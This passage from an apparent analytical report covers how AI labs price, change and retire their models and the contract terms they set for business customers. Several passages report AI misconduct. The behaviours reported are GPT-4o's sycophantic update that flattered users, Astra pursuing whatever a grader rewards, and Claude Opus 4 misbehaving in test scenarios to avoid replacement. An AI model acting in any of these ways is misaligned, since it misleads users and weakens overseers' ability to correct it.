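| Chat subscription | Anthropic | The subscriber and Anthropic | Anthropic, if the subscriber costs less than the fee |
| Company seat | Anthropic, with some settings for the employer | The employer and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Coding or office agent | Anthropic, while the user grants access to files and programs | Depends on the account the user signs in with | Anthropic |
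| Resale by a cloud provider | The customer's programmers | The customer, the cloud provider and, for Fable and Mythos, Anthropic | Anthropic, minus the cloud provider's share |

API customers have the most control. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic as saying it builds its own applications from the same components it sells to these customers. Some of them therefore compete with Anthropic. For example, a company that sells a coding tool based on Claude pays Anthropic for every token, while Anthropic offers programmers its own coding agent, Claude Code, for a flat fee.

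Claude Code plans, writes and tests programs. Claude Cowork does similar work for office staff, reading their files and operating their applications. Anthropic's consumer terms cover both agents when used through a personal plan, and its commercial terms cover them when used through a company account. In 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train models on their conversations. It does not train on business customers' data by default. An employee who signs in with a personal account may therefore put the employer's code under terms the employer never accepted.

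When a company buys seats, usage limits apply to each member and not to the team as a whole, according to Anthropic's *About Team and Enterprise Plan Usage* (January 2026). If 15 of a firm's 20 employees hardly use Claude, the other five can't use their unused allowance, so the saving goes to Anthropic. Large customers have been moving away from this arrangement. By the summer, Anthropic was calling its seat-based Enterprise plans "legacy" and also offering Enterprise seats that charge for usage.

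Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud services. Sales through them rose from about 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's analysis of the share filing, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. The cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation cited by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. They bill the customers and can see Anthropic's prices and terms, even though Amazon and Google sell competing models.

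Anthropic records this commission as a sales expense, so the commission does not reduce the 85% margin in its accounts. If the rate was still 16% in the first half of 2026, the commission came to about $1.25 billion, and subtracting it would reduce the margin to roughly 78%.

The same commission makes Anthropic's revenue harder to compare with OpenAI's. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) notes that OpenAI records only its own share of some cloud sales, which would be $84 in this example. In September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was heading for more than $65 billion and OpenAI's for more than $40 billion. Counting only Anthropic's share would lower its total by about $5 billion, so the accounting explains only a small part of the gap.

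### Light users pay for heavy ones

A flat fee is profitable only if enough subscribers use much less than they pay for. Suppose 100 people each pay $100 a month, 95 of them cost the seller $40 each, and the other five cost $1,500 each. The seller collects $10,000, spends $11,300 and loses $1,300. If it limits usage so that the heavy users cost $400 each, its costs fall to $5,800 and it makes a profit of $4,200.

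The uncapped plan loses money with five heavy users but would make $160 with four. With the cap, the seller could have 16 heavy users in every hundred without losing money.

Raising the price can increase the seller's loss, because the people who use the plan least are the most likely to leave. A fee of $113 would cover the original costs if everyone stayed, but if 20 light users left, the seller would lose $1,460, more than it lost at $100.

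Usage varies widely among Anthropic's business customers. According to 华尔街见闻, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, or nearly $1,500. These customers pay for what they use, so heavy use brings Anthropic more revenue. A subscriber with the same habits would pay $100 or $200 a month.

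Serving such a subscriber would cost Anthropic far less than $1,500, perhaps $220 at its average ratio of serving costs to revenue. But when computing power is short, the subscriber takes up chips that could serve someone paying full price.

Claude's cheapest paid plan for individuals, Pro, costs $20 a month and has two usage limits, one covering five hours and the other a week. The five-hour limit spreads demand so that subscribers don't all use the servers heavily at the same time. The weekly limit caps how much each subscriber can cost Anthropic. Anthropic can add other limits at its discretion, and the fee doesn't cover API use.

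### Agents and the end of unlimited use

Coding agents can use more computing power than chat because they can work through the night and a programmer can run several at once, whereas people using chat stop to read the answers. Claude subscribers originally had only a five-hour usage limit, which became stricter when demand was high. Sawers reported in *Why Claude Code is capping power users* that Anthropic added weekly caps in the summer of 2025.

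Anthropic expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said that some people were running Claude Code around the clock, others were sharing accounts or reselling access, and one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. The most expensive plan still allowed an estimated 240 to 480 hours a week of Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model. A single agent could not reach that limit, because a week has only 168 hours. The plan also allowed 24 to 40 hours a week of Opus 4, the best model at the time, which an ordinary programmer could use up in a working week.

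The next dispute was about harnesses that Anthropic had not written. Programmers had found that they could connect a Claude subscription to outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and get far more use than the same money would buy through the API. Anthropic restricted this in stages:

- In January 2026, it blocked subscription logins in outside tools, which locked out developers who were paying $100 to $200 a month.
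- In February, its documentation stated that using these logins "in any other product, tool, or service" broke its terms. After an outcry, Anthropic said nothing was changing, as Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* recounts.
- From April 4, subscriptions no longer covered outside tools, and users had to pay API prices for them. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* estimated that heavy users' bills could reach hundreds or thousands of dollars.

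Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told an unhappy customer that he knew the change was painful but Anthropic was trying to serve as many people as possible. His explanation is plausible, because outside tools can run for longer and also make the same work more expensive. If a tool rearranges the start of each request, for example, the servers can't reuse their stored results, and uncached input on Fable 5.2 costs 40 times as much as cached input.

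Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the rule, which gave subscribers a strong incentive to use Claude Code instead of a rival harness. OpenAI took advantage of the bad feeling. In February it hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and said it would support the project through a foundation.

Reselling a subscription damages the subscriber pool more than using an outside tool does. If ten light users share one $100 plan, each pays $10, and the lab loses the unused allowances that offset the cost of serving its other subscribers. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was already acting against people who resold tokens and businesses that used consumer plans. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) that took effect on November 12 also covers people who buy Claude through "authorized resellers", and anyone who breaks the policy may lose access.

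Other coding products had the same problem, and many were less able to absorb the cost because they buy tokens from the labs. Cursor, a popular code editor, used to include 500 requests a month in its $20 plan. In 2025 it replaced that allowance with limits based on how much computing the requests used, because a long agent task could cost many times as much as a simple question. Some customers got unexpected charges, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

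Cursor's $200 plan gave subscribers $400 worth of model use plus a bonus, according to *Clarification on ultra limit*, a thread on the company's forum. If Cursor paid the labs' list prices, it would lose money on any subscriber who used more than $200 worth.

Google changed how it described the top plan for Antigravity, its coding product, after customers had signed up. It first advertised the plan with "No weekly rate limit", but users noticed that they had to wait two days before they could use Claude models again, which Google offers alongside its own. Google then changed the description to "Highest weekly rate limits", and users complained about the change in *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, a thread on its forum.

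### What "20 times more" meant

Anthropic advertised its $100 and $200 Max plans as giving 5 and 20 times more usage than Pro. That was true of each five-hour session, but the weekly limits rose by less. Two subscribers sued in June 2026, calculating that for one Claude model, the $100 plan gave only 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 plan only six times. By their figures, the $200 plan cost $33 for the weekly usage that Pro provided for $20.

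Anthropic responded that customers should have understood that the multiples applied to each session, and pointed to a help page. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a federal magistrate judge in California let the main claims continue on November 6. The judge noted that the explanation was two links away from the sales pages, and that monthly subscribers could reasonably expect the promise to apply to the month. The subscribers can pursue claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, but the judge rejected their claim that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. He has not decided whether Anthropic misled anyone.

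A week before the ruling, Anthropic had dropped the numbers from the plans' names. The $100 plan is now Max, and the $200 plan is Ultra. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) reports that Anthropic's help pages list a weekly allowance of 5 times Pro's for Max and 10 times Pro's for Ultra. A unit of weekly use therefore costs the same on all three plans.

Anthropic also removed the five-hour limit for Ultra subscribers whose accounts pass an automatic fraud check. This cost Anthropic fairly little, because it kept the weekly limit and a separate weekly cap on Fable. A customer can now use up the week's allowance in a couple of days without costing Anthropic more over the week. OpenAI had just doubled the allowances on several of its coding and office plans, as 凤凰网's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额* (2026) reported.

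An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects subscriptions to disappear as agents use more tokens. Large companies are moving to usage billing, but the October changes suggest that the labs still want individual subscribers. Anthropic told investors in a filing that programmers and other professionals often start using Claude themselves and then persuade their employers to buy it. A plan loses money on its heaviest users, but they may be the people whose recommendation a company trusts most. Anthropic acknowledges in the same filing that changing the limits may damage its reputation.

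### Choosing which model answers

Labs sell their models in tiers. Anthropic's range goes from the small, cheap Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's latest generation includes Luna, Sol and Astra. API customers specify which model they want, while the lab can choose the model for people using a chat window.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a program called a router sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned before answering. The choice depended on how difficult the question seemed, which tools the answer would need, and whether the user had written something like "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router partly on records of when users switched models themselves. The company also removed older models from ChatGPT's menu.

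The launch of GPT-5 went badly. Its automatic router broke down for part of a day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and many users missed the conversational style of an older model, GPT-4o. Within a week OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers and let people choose between fast, reasoning and automatic modes. In December 2025 it removed automatic routing from its free and cheapest plans, where users then got the fast model unless they selected reasoning.

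Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, so the new system had given better answers to many people who never used the menu. But it also cost more. If a fast answer costs 0.2 cents and a reasoned one 4 cents, raising the share of reasoned answers from 10% to 20% increases the average cost by about two thirds.

A company that charges a flat fee saves money whenever its router picks the fast model, and users will find it hard to tell whether the router classified their question as easy or the company wanted to cut costs. Users who pay per token worry instead that the router will pick the expensive model unnecessarily, because the company earns more from it.

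Anthropic now relies mostly on usage limits to steer subscribers between models, though safety rules also pass some of Fable's requests to an Opus model. In January 2026 it warned people with standard company seats that Opus 4.5 would use up their weekly allowance faster than Sonnet, and recommended Sonnet for everyday work. For premium Team seats, it made Opus the default and doubled the weekly limits. Fable's separate weekly cap works similarly. Subscribers therefore choose the model themselves, and although they know how much an answer matters, they may have little idea which model can handle the question.

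### Previews and betas

Labs often release a product as a "research preview" or "beta" before they consider it finished. Customers get it early, and the lab learns how people use it. Labs also use the label to warn customers that features and limits may change. Claude Design, for example, had weekly allowances during its beta, but Anthropic said they could change. Anthropic also said the product did not yet support audit logs or usage tracking. A bank that has to keep records of what its staff do therefore could not use it, though a designer working alone might not care.

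Previews vary in length. OpenAI kept a waiting list for its GPT-3 API for 17 months. Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025 and became a regular product three months later. Cowork started as a preview in January 2026, and by September Anthropic was merging it with the main Claude application. A preview can also have many users. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that Cowork's adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage.

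A research preview can also start earning money quickly. OpenAI was selling a ChatGPT subscription about nine weeks after launching ChatGPT as a research preview. Customers can infer little from the label about how much a company depends on a product, and products without the label also come with few guarantees. According to the help page for Anthropic's Pro plan, a finished product, Anthropic may change prices and plans at its discretion and does not guarantee uninterrupted service.

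### Advertising

Free users also cost money to serve, and OpenAI began showing them advertisements in February 2026. By the end of August, annualised advertising revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). This was about 2.5% of the company's total annualised revenue at the time. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported in October that the number of advertisers had grown from 20,000 to more than 100,000 in about two months.

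OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure may not last, since shops advertise most at that time of year.

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even $3 billion a year in advertising revenue is only about 25 cents a month for each of them. At OpenAI's API prices, that would buy about 1,000 answers of 500 output tokens each from GPT-6 Luna, but only 12 from GPT-6.2 Astra. Advertising at this level can pay for a good deal of free access to small models, but hardly any to the best model.

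Anthropic has no advertising business, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign of plans for one in its share filing. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, arguing that advertising would give a company reasons to prolong conversations or steer them towards a purchase. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if that remains true, OpenAI now earns more from advertising when free users spend longer with ChatGPT, whereas a flat subscription is more profitable when subscribers use it less.

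Anthropic can turn down advertising revenue more easily than OpenAI could, because most of its revenue comes from businesses and it has far fewer free users to support. Anthropic records the cost of free users' computing as a sales and marketing expense. Without advertisements, free users bring in revenue only if they subscribe or persuade an employer to buy Claude.

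## Keeping a product steady while the model changes

A company that builds its work around Claude or ChatGPT depends on a product that its maker keeps changing. New models get the most attention, but the lab also rewrites the instructions sent with each request, updates the software that runs the model, alters default settings and retrains its safeguards. Any of these changes can cause a regression, meaning the product gets worse at something it used to do well.

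### What a snapshot freezes

API customers who request a specific snapshot of a model keep the same weights. They also write their own instructions and can set how much the model reasons. The lab makes most of these choices for people who use a chat app or Claude Code.

| What can change | API customer using a snapshot | User of a chat app or coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed until retirement | The lab can update or remove the model |
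| System instructions | The customer writes them | The lab can rewrite them at any time |
| Amount of reasoning | The customer can set it | The lab sets a default, which the user can often change |
| Serving software | The lab can change it | The lab can change it |
| Safeguard classifiers | The lab can change them | The lab can change them |

Even a careful API customer can't prevent changes to the serving software or the safeguards, such as the stricter classifier on Fable 5. Anthropic tells customers who notice a change in a snapshot's behaviour that an update to its infrastructure is the most likely cause.

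Some model names are aliases that point to the newest snapshot. Anthropic used to move its aliases within about a week of a new release, and advised customers to use dated names in finished products. Its newer models have no aliases, but OpenAI still offers aliases for its models. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after its snapshot shut down. OpenAI lists December 11, 2026 as the final day for both.

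### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse although its weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what went wrong:

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Requests affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Anthropic corrected the routing |
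| A wrong setting put stray characters in answers | August 25 to September 2 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic reversed the change and added a test for such characters |
| A compiler fault discarded the likeliest token | Late August to September 12 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic reversed the change and adopted a more exact method |

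The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic among its servers made this far more common. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong place. The fault was much rarer on Amazon's Bedrock service, where it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

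An earlier workaround had hidden the fault in the compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, because two parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and could identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. This fault affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. In the earlier example of an unpaid bill, the software might have discarded "overdue", which had a probability of 0.8, and chosen from the remaining tokens. Whether the fault appeared depended on the batch size and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

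Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Ordinary outages are much easier to spot and repair. When Fable 5.2 started returning errors on November 27, 2026, Anthropic deployed a fix six minutes after its first public notice, according to its *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code got worse in March and April 2026 because of changes Anthropic made to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three such changes, none of which affected the API.

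On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium reasoning had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. After many users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

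On March 26, Anthropic tried to make sessions cheaper to resume after a break of more than an hour, by deleting Claude's older reasoning once. A bug deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept editing programs without any record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some subscribers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most sessions on the company's own machines. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

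The last change came with Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. The new model wrote at great length, so Anthropic added a line to its instructions telling it to keep final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers then ran a wider set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and found that this line lowered the score on one test by 3%. Anthropic removed it after four days.

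The company published its explanation on April 23, seven weeks after the first change, and reset every subscriber's usage limits. By then some subscribers had cancelled, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that programmers needed to hear about the problem while it was happening.

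Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. These events are consistent with that promise because the weights stayed the same, but the promise is narrow. Anthropic deliberately chose a lower default that gave most users faster but somewhat weaker answers, and a user can't easily tell a weaker model from the same model thinking less.

Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model, to have more of its staff use the public version, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. OpenAI had a similar problem that September. The head of Codex, its coding product, announced that his team had worked with users to find and fix several defects behind complaints about GPT-6 Astra, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026).

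### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A lab can also release the model it meant to release and then find that the training went wrong. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

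In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers by combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If only quality counts, training favours the honest answer. If approval makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.76, so training favours flattery. The same is true whenever approval makes up more than a quarter of the total.

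The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite their concerns because the users who tried it seemed to like it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

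The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering users, the flattery would improve its test results while making it a worse model. The testers had no numbers, but their judgement was independent of the new reward signal.

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update reached all users by Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish the share of users affected, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems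 with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the A/B test results looked good.

### A stronger model that people disliked

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unfamiliar games. OpenAI also reported record results in professional and scientific work, at less than a third of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that on the first day, the programmer Theo Browne called the release the worst model launch in OpenAI's history, and Matt Shumer, who used to run the AI company HyperWrite, called the model basically unusable. Browne hated using it even though he conceded that it wrote better code than before, was extremely good at operating a computer, and caught mistakes that other models missed.

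Mowshowitz (2026) found that most of the reactions to the model he collected in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* were negative. He thinks Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants, and tends to pursue whatever an automated grader would reward. A model can get better at benchmarks, which state their goals precisely, without getting better at helping people at work, who leave a lot unsaid. When the model was released, Altman admitted that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

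These reactions come from people who write about AI or test it publicly, and other customers may feel differently. An insurer, for example, might highly value a model that asks permission before acting. Astra did this in healthcare and insurance tasks on one benchmark of professional tasks, which is partly why it scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best.

Labs should still consider how popular a model is with users, even though popularity misled OpenAI in April 2025. A programmer's complaint after days of work with a model is much better evidence of its usefulness than a thumbs-up, which records how someone felt a few seconds after reading an answer.

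### Why faults are hard to notice

Labs have trouble detecting small regressions because a model's scores vary even when the model hasn't changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 77%, a lab needs nearly 3,000 independent trials of each version. Even if the early routing fault had ruined every answer it touched, it would have lowered an 80% success rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, which takes around 62,000 trials of each version to detect. Claude also often recovers from a single mistake, so the damage barely showed up in Anthropic's tests.

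The tests might not have reached the faulty servers either. Anthropic now runs some of its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Reading customers' conversations would help, but Anthropic limits when its engineers may do so, especially if the customer has not sent the conversation in as feedback. This rule is good, but it slows repairs. In 2025 the engineers knew that people were unhappy with some answers but often couldn't read them.

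Complaints alone are a poor guide to whether a model has changed because people also complain when nothing has changed. If a model fails one request in ten and a million people each make five requests, about ten of them will see all five fail by chance. Some of those ten will reasonably conclude that the model has got worse and post about it. Users also can't check which model is answering. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a forum thread from September 2026, a user describes a sudden and repeatable decline but acknowledges being unable to verify this.

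### Notice before retirement

A customer who avoids every other change still has to move when the lab retires the snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but previews may get only about two weeks. Anthropic promises 60 days and lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, normally a year after its release. It gave Claude 2 users six months' notice in 2025, but has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025.

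OpenAI has not always given the full six months' notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027, three months later. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no such reason in the announcement. A developer on OpenAI's community forum complained that the shutdown was coming "without required notice".

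Cloud companies and other resellers may retire a model on their own dates. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on June 15, 2026, but the data company Snowflake told its customers in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that the model would stop working there on May 1. When OpenAI removed models from ChatGPT that February, Patel (2026), a Microsoft cloud customer, asked in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* which date applied to him so that he could switch "before my prod goes down", meaning the system his business was running on.

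Moving to a successor model takes more than changing the model's name in the code. A company leaving Claude Opus 4.5 for Opus 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends, may have to remove temperature settings from its requests and budget for the newer models' higher token counts. It may also need to rewrite instructions that suited the old model. Anthropic itself spent several weeks adapting Claude Code to Opus 4.7.

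Customers who have fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on their own examples, lose more when it is retired, because OpenAI shuts down their version along with it. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and even existing customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write in its house style will lose that model on January 14, and may then have to reproduce the style using only instructions to a general model.

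### The end of GPT-4o

In August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o to get GPT-4o back, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI gave in within 24 hours and restored the model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman assured subscribers that they would get ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to give newer models a warmer style. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

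The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers and most of the people in the total could not have chosen it. Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people a day. Some treated the model as a companion, and the newer models' safeguards discouraged such relationships. OpenAI may have had good reasons to discourage them, particularly after the sycophancy episode, but those reasons don't explain why it gave people two weeks to adjust when it normally gives businesses months. The removal also could not save the whole cost of running GPT-4o, because the model stayed in the API for almost another year.

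### Keeping retired models

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights is cheap, but keeping a model available is expensive. The cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to the number on offer, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. One copy of a large model occupies tens of chips even if hardly anyone uses it. To use invented figures, a copy that needed 32 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $560,000 a year to keep ready.

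Anthropic's reasons for retiring models more gently go beyond customers' convenience. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no acceptable way to object, and the company hopes gentler retirements will make this less likely. It also thinks models might have interests of their own, though it calls this the most speculative reason. It therefore interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the company's commitments as going beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but wanted it to do more to preserve access.

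So far, only Claude Opus 3 has received much more than storage. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, as described in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised the same for other models, so a business can't plan on it.

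### How customers protect themselves

The safest way to change models is to run both for a while and compare them. OpenAI recommends comparing their answers, delays and costs on typical requests. Suppose the owner of the invoice tool runs 2,000 invoices through each model, at roughly a cent apiece, and the models disagree on 20, so a bookkeeper has to check only those. If the old model was right about 15 of them and the new one about the other five, the owner has good reason to delay the switch, because two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. This method can't find mistakes that both models make in the same way, and some disagreements will be ordinary variation between runs.

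Customers should keep such tests somewhere they control. OpenAI scheduled its own testing service to close on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move to another tool, Promptfoo. The closing date was 11 days before GPT-5's scheduled shutdown.

Buying the same model from two suppliers helps with some faults. A company that could send its Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon would have avoided most of the routing trouble in 2025. Software can switch suppliers automatically when requests fail, but it won't switch when the answers merely get worse. A second supplier also helps little if the lab withdraws the model everywhere. A model from another lab protects against that too, but the customer has to write and test two sets of instructions.

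Other customers delay their upgrades. A business that stayed on Opus 4.5 until its retirement notice in November 2026 could go straight to Opus 5.5, skipping four models and avoiding four rounds of testing. But it would have to deal with a year's changes at once, within 60 days of the notice. Models no more than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so most spending shifts to newer models sooner than this.

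## Contracts and liability for wrong or harmful output

A model will give some wrong answers however carefully a business tests it. Under the labs' standard contracts, the business usually pays for the damage those answers cause.

### What the labs promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the terms of OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI terms come from the May 2025 version of its general agreement for businesses and from its *Service terms* (2026). Google sells Gemini directly to developers under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and through Google Cloud. The liability cap, uptime promise and copyright cover shown for Google come from the Google Cloud contracts.

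| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Working service | Sold "as is" | Will match its documentation in all important respects | Uptime target only |
| Uptime | No promise in the standard terms | Has offered 99.9% with some reserved capacity | 99.5% a month |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
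| Copyright claims over output | Covered, with no cap | Covered, with no cap | Covered for listed services |
| Checking answers | The customer, who must also warn its users | The customer | The customer |
| Restricted uses | Competing products, unapproved resale | Competing models | Competing models, clinical practice, medical advice |

OpenAI's promise that its product will work as documented comes closest to a guarantee of quality. If the documentation describes a feature that returns answers in a fixed format, and the feature stops working, the customer has grounds for complaint. The promise does not cover an invoice tool that returns the wrong amount in the right format.

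Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* allows 216 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Downtime counts only when more than 5% of valid requests return server errors for at least five minutes in a row. After a five-hour outage, a customer with a $20,000 monthly bill could claim a $2,000 credit if it applied within 30 days and supplied its logs. Credits are capped at half the monthly bill. Wrong answers don't count as server errors, so the service could meet its uptime target even if Gemini misread every invoice for a month.

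The labs promise more about copyright. If an author sues a business for publishing text that Claude wrote, Anthropic will defend the business and pay any judgment. This promise covers only whether the text infringes someone's rights, not whether it is true. It makes sense for the labs to carry this risk, because they chose the training data and customers can't inspect it.

These promises have important exceptions. Anthropic won't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's own changes to the text, while OpenAI's exception applies wherever the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's product. Under a literal reading, an advertising agency that rewrote one sentence could lose all its cover from OpenAI, but only the cover for that sentence from Anthropic. OpenAI's promise also names API and Enterprise customers but not those on ChatGPT Business, its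 plan for smaller firms. It excludes betas, and Google Cloud covers only generally available versions of Gemini, so a business that builds its product on a preview gives up this protection as well as stability.

Customers take on the most responsibility when they use agents. Google makes developers "solely responsible" for what their agents do and forbids them from automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation. OpenAI makes users responsible for their agents' purchases and expects closer supervision when more is at stake. But people buy agents largely to avoid supervising the work, so the duty to supervise becomes less realistic as agents improve. Claude, for example, can now approve many of its own actions in Chrome.

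Restrictions on use can protect the public, and they give a lab a defence if a customer ignores them. Google bars its robotics models from safety-critical work. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet it sells ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells clinicians not to rely mainly on its output. A lab can also lose customers over its restrictions, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

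A customer has little recourse if the lab withdraws or weakens the service. Anthropic can suspend access when the law requires it and accepts no liability for the consequences. A business that lost sales in a shutdown like the one in June 2026 would have no claim under these terms. If an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer's remedy is to leave with 30 days' notice.

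### A refund that does not exist

Suppose a furniture shop runs a support agent on Claude. The agent tells 400 customers that they will each get $150 back for a late delivery, but the shop has no such policy. The customers hold the shop to the promise, which costs it $60,000.

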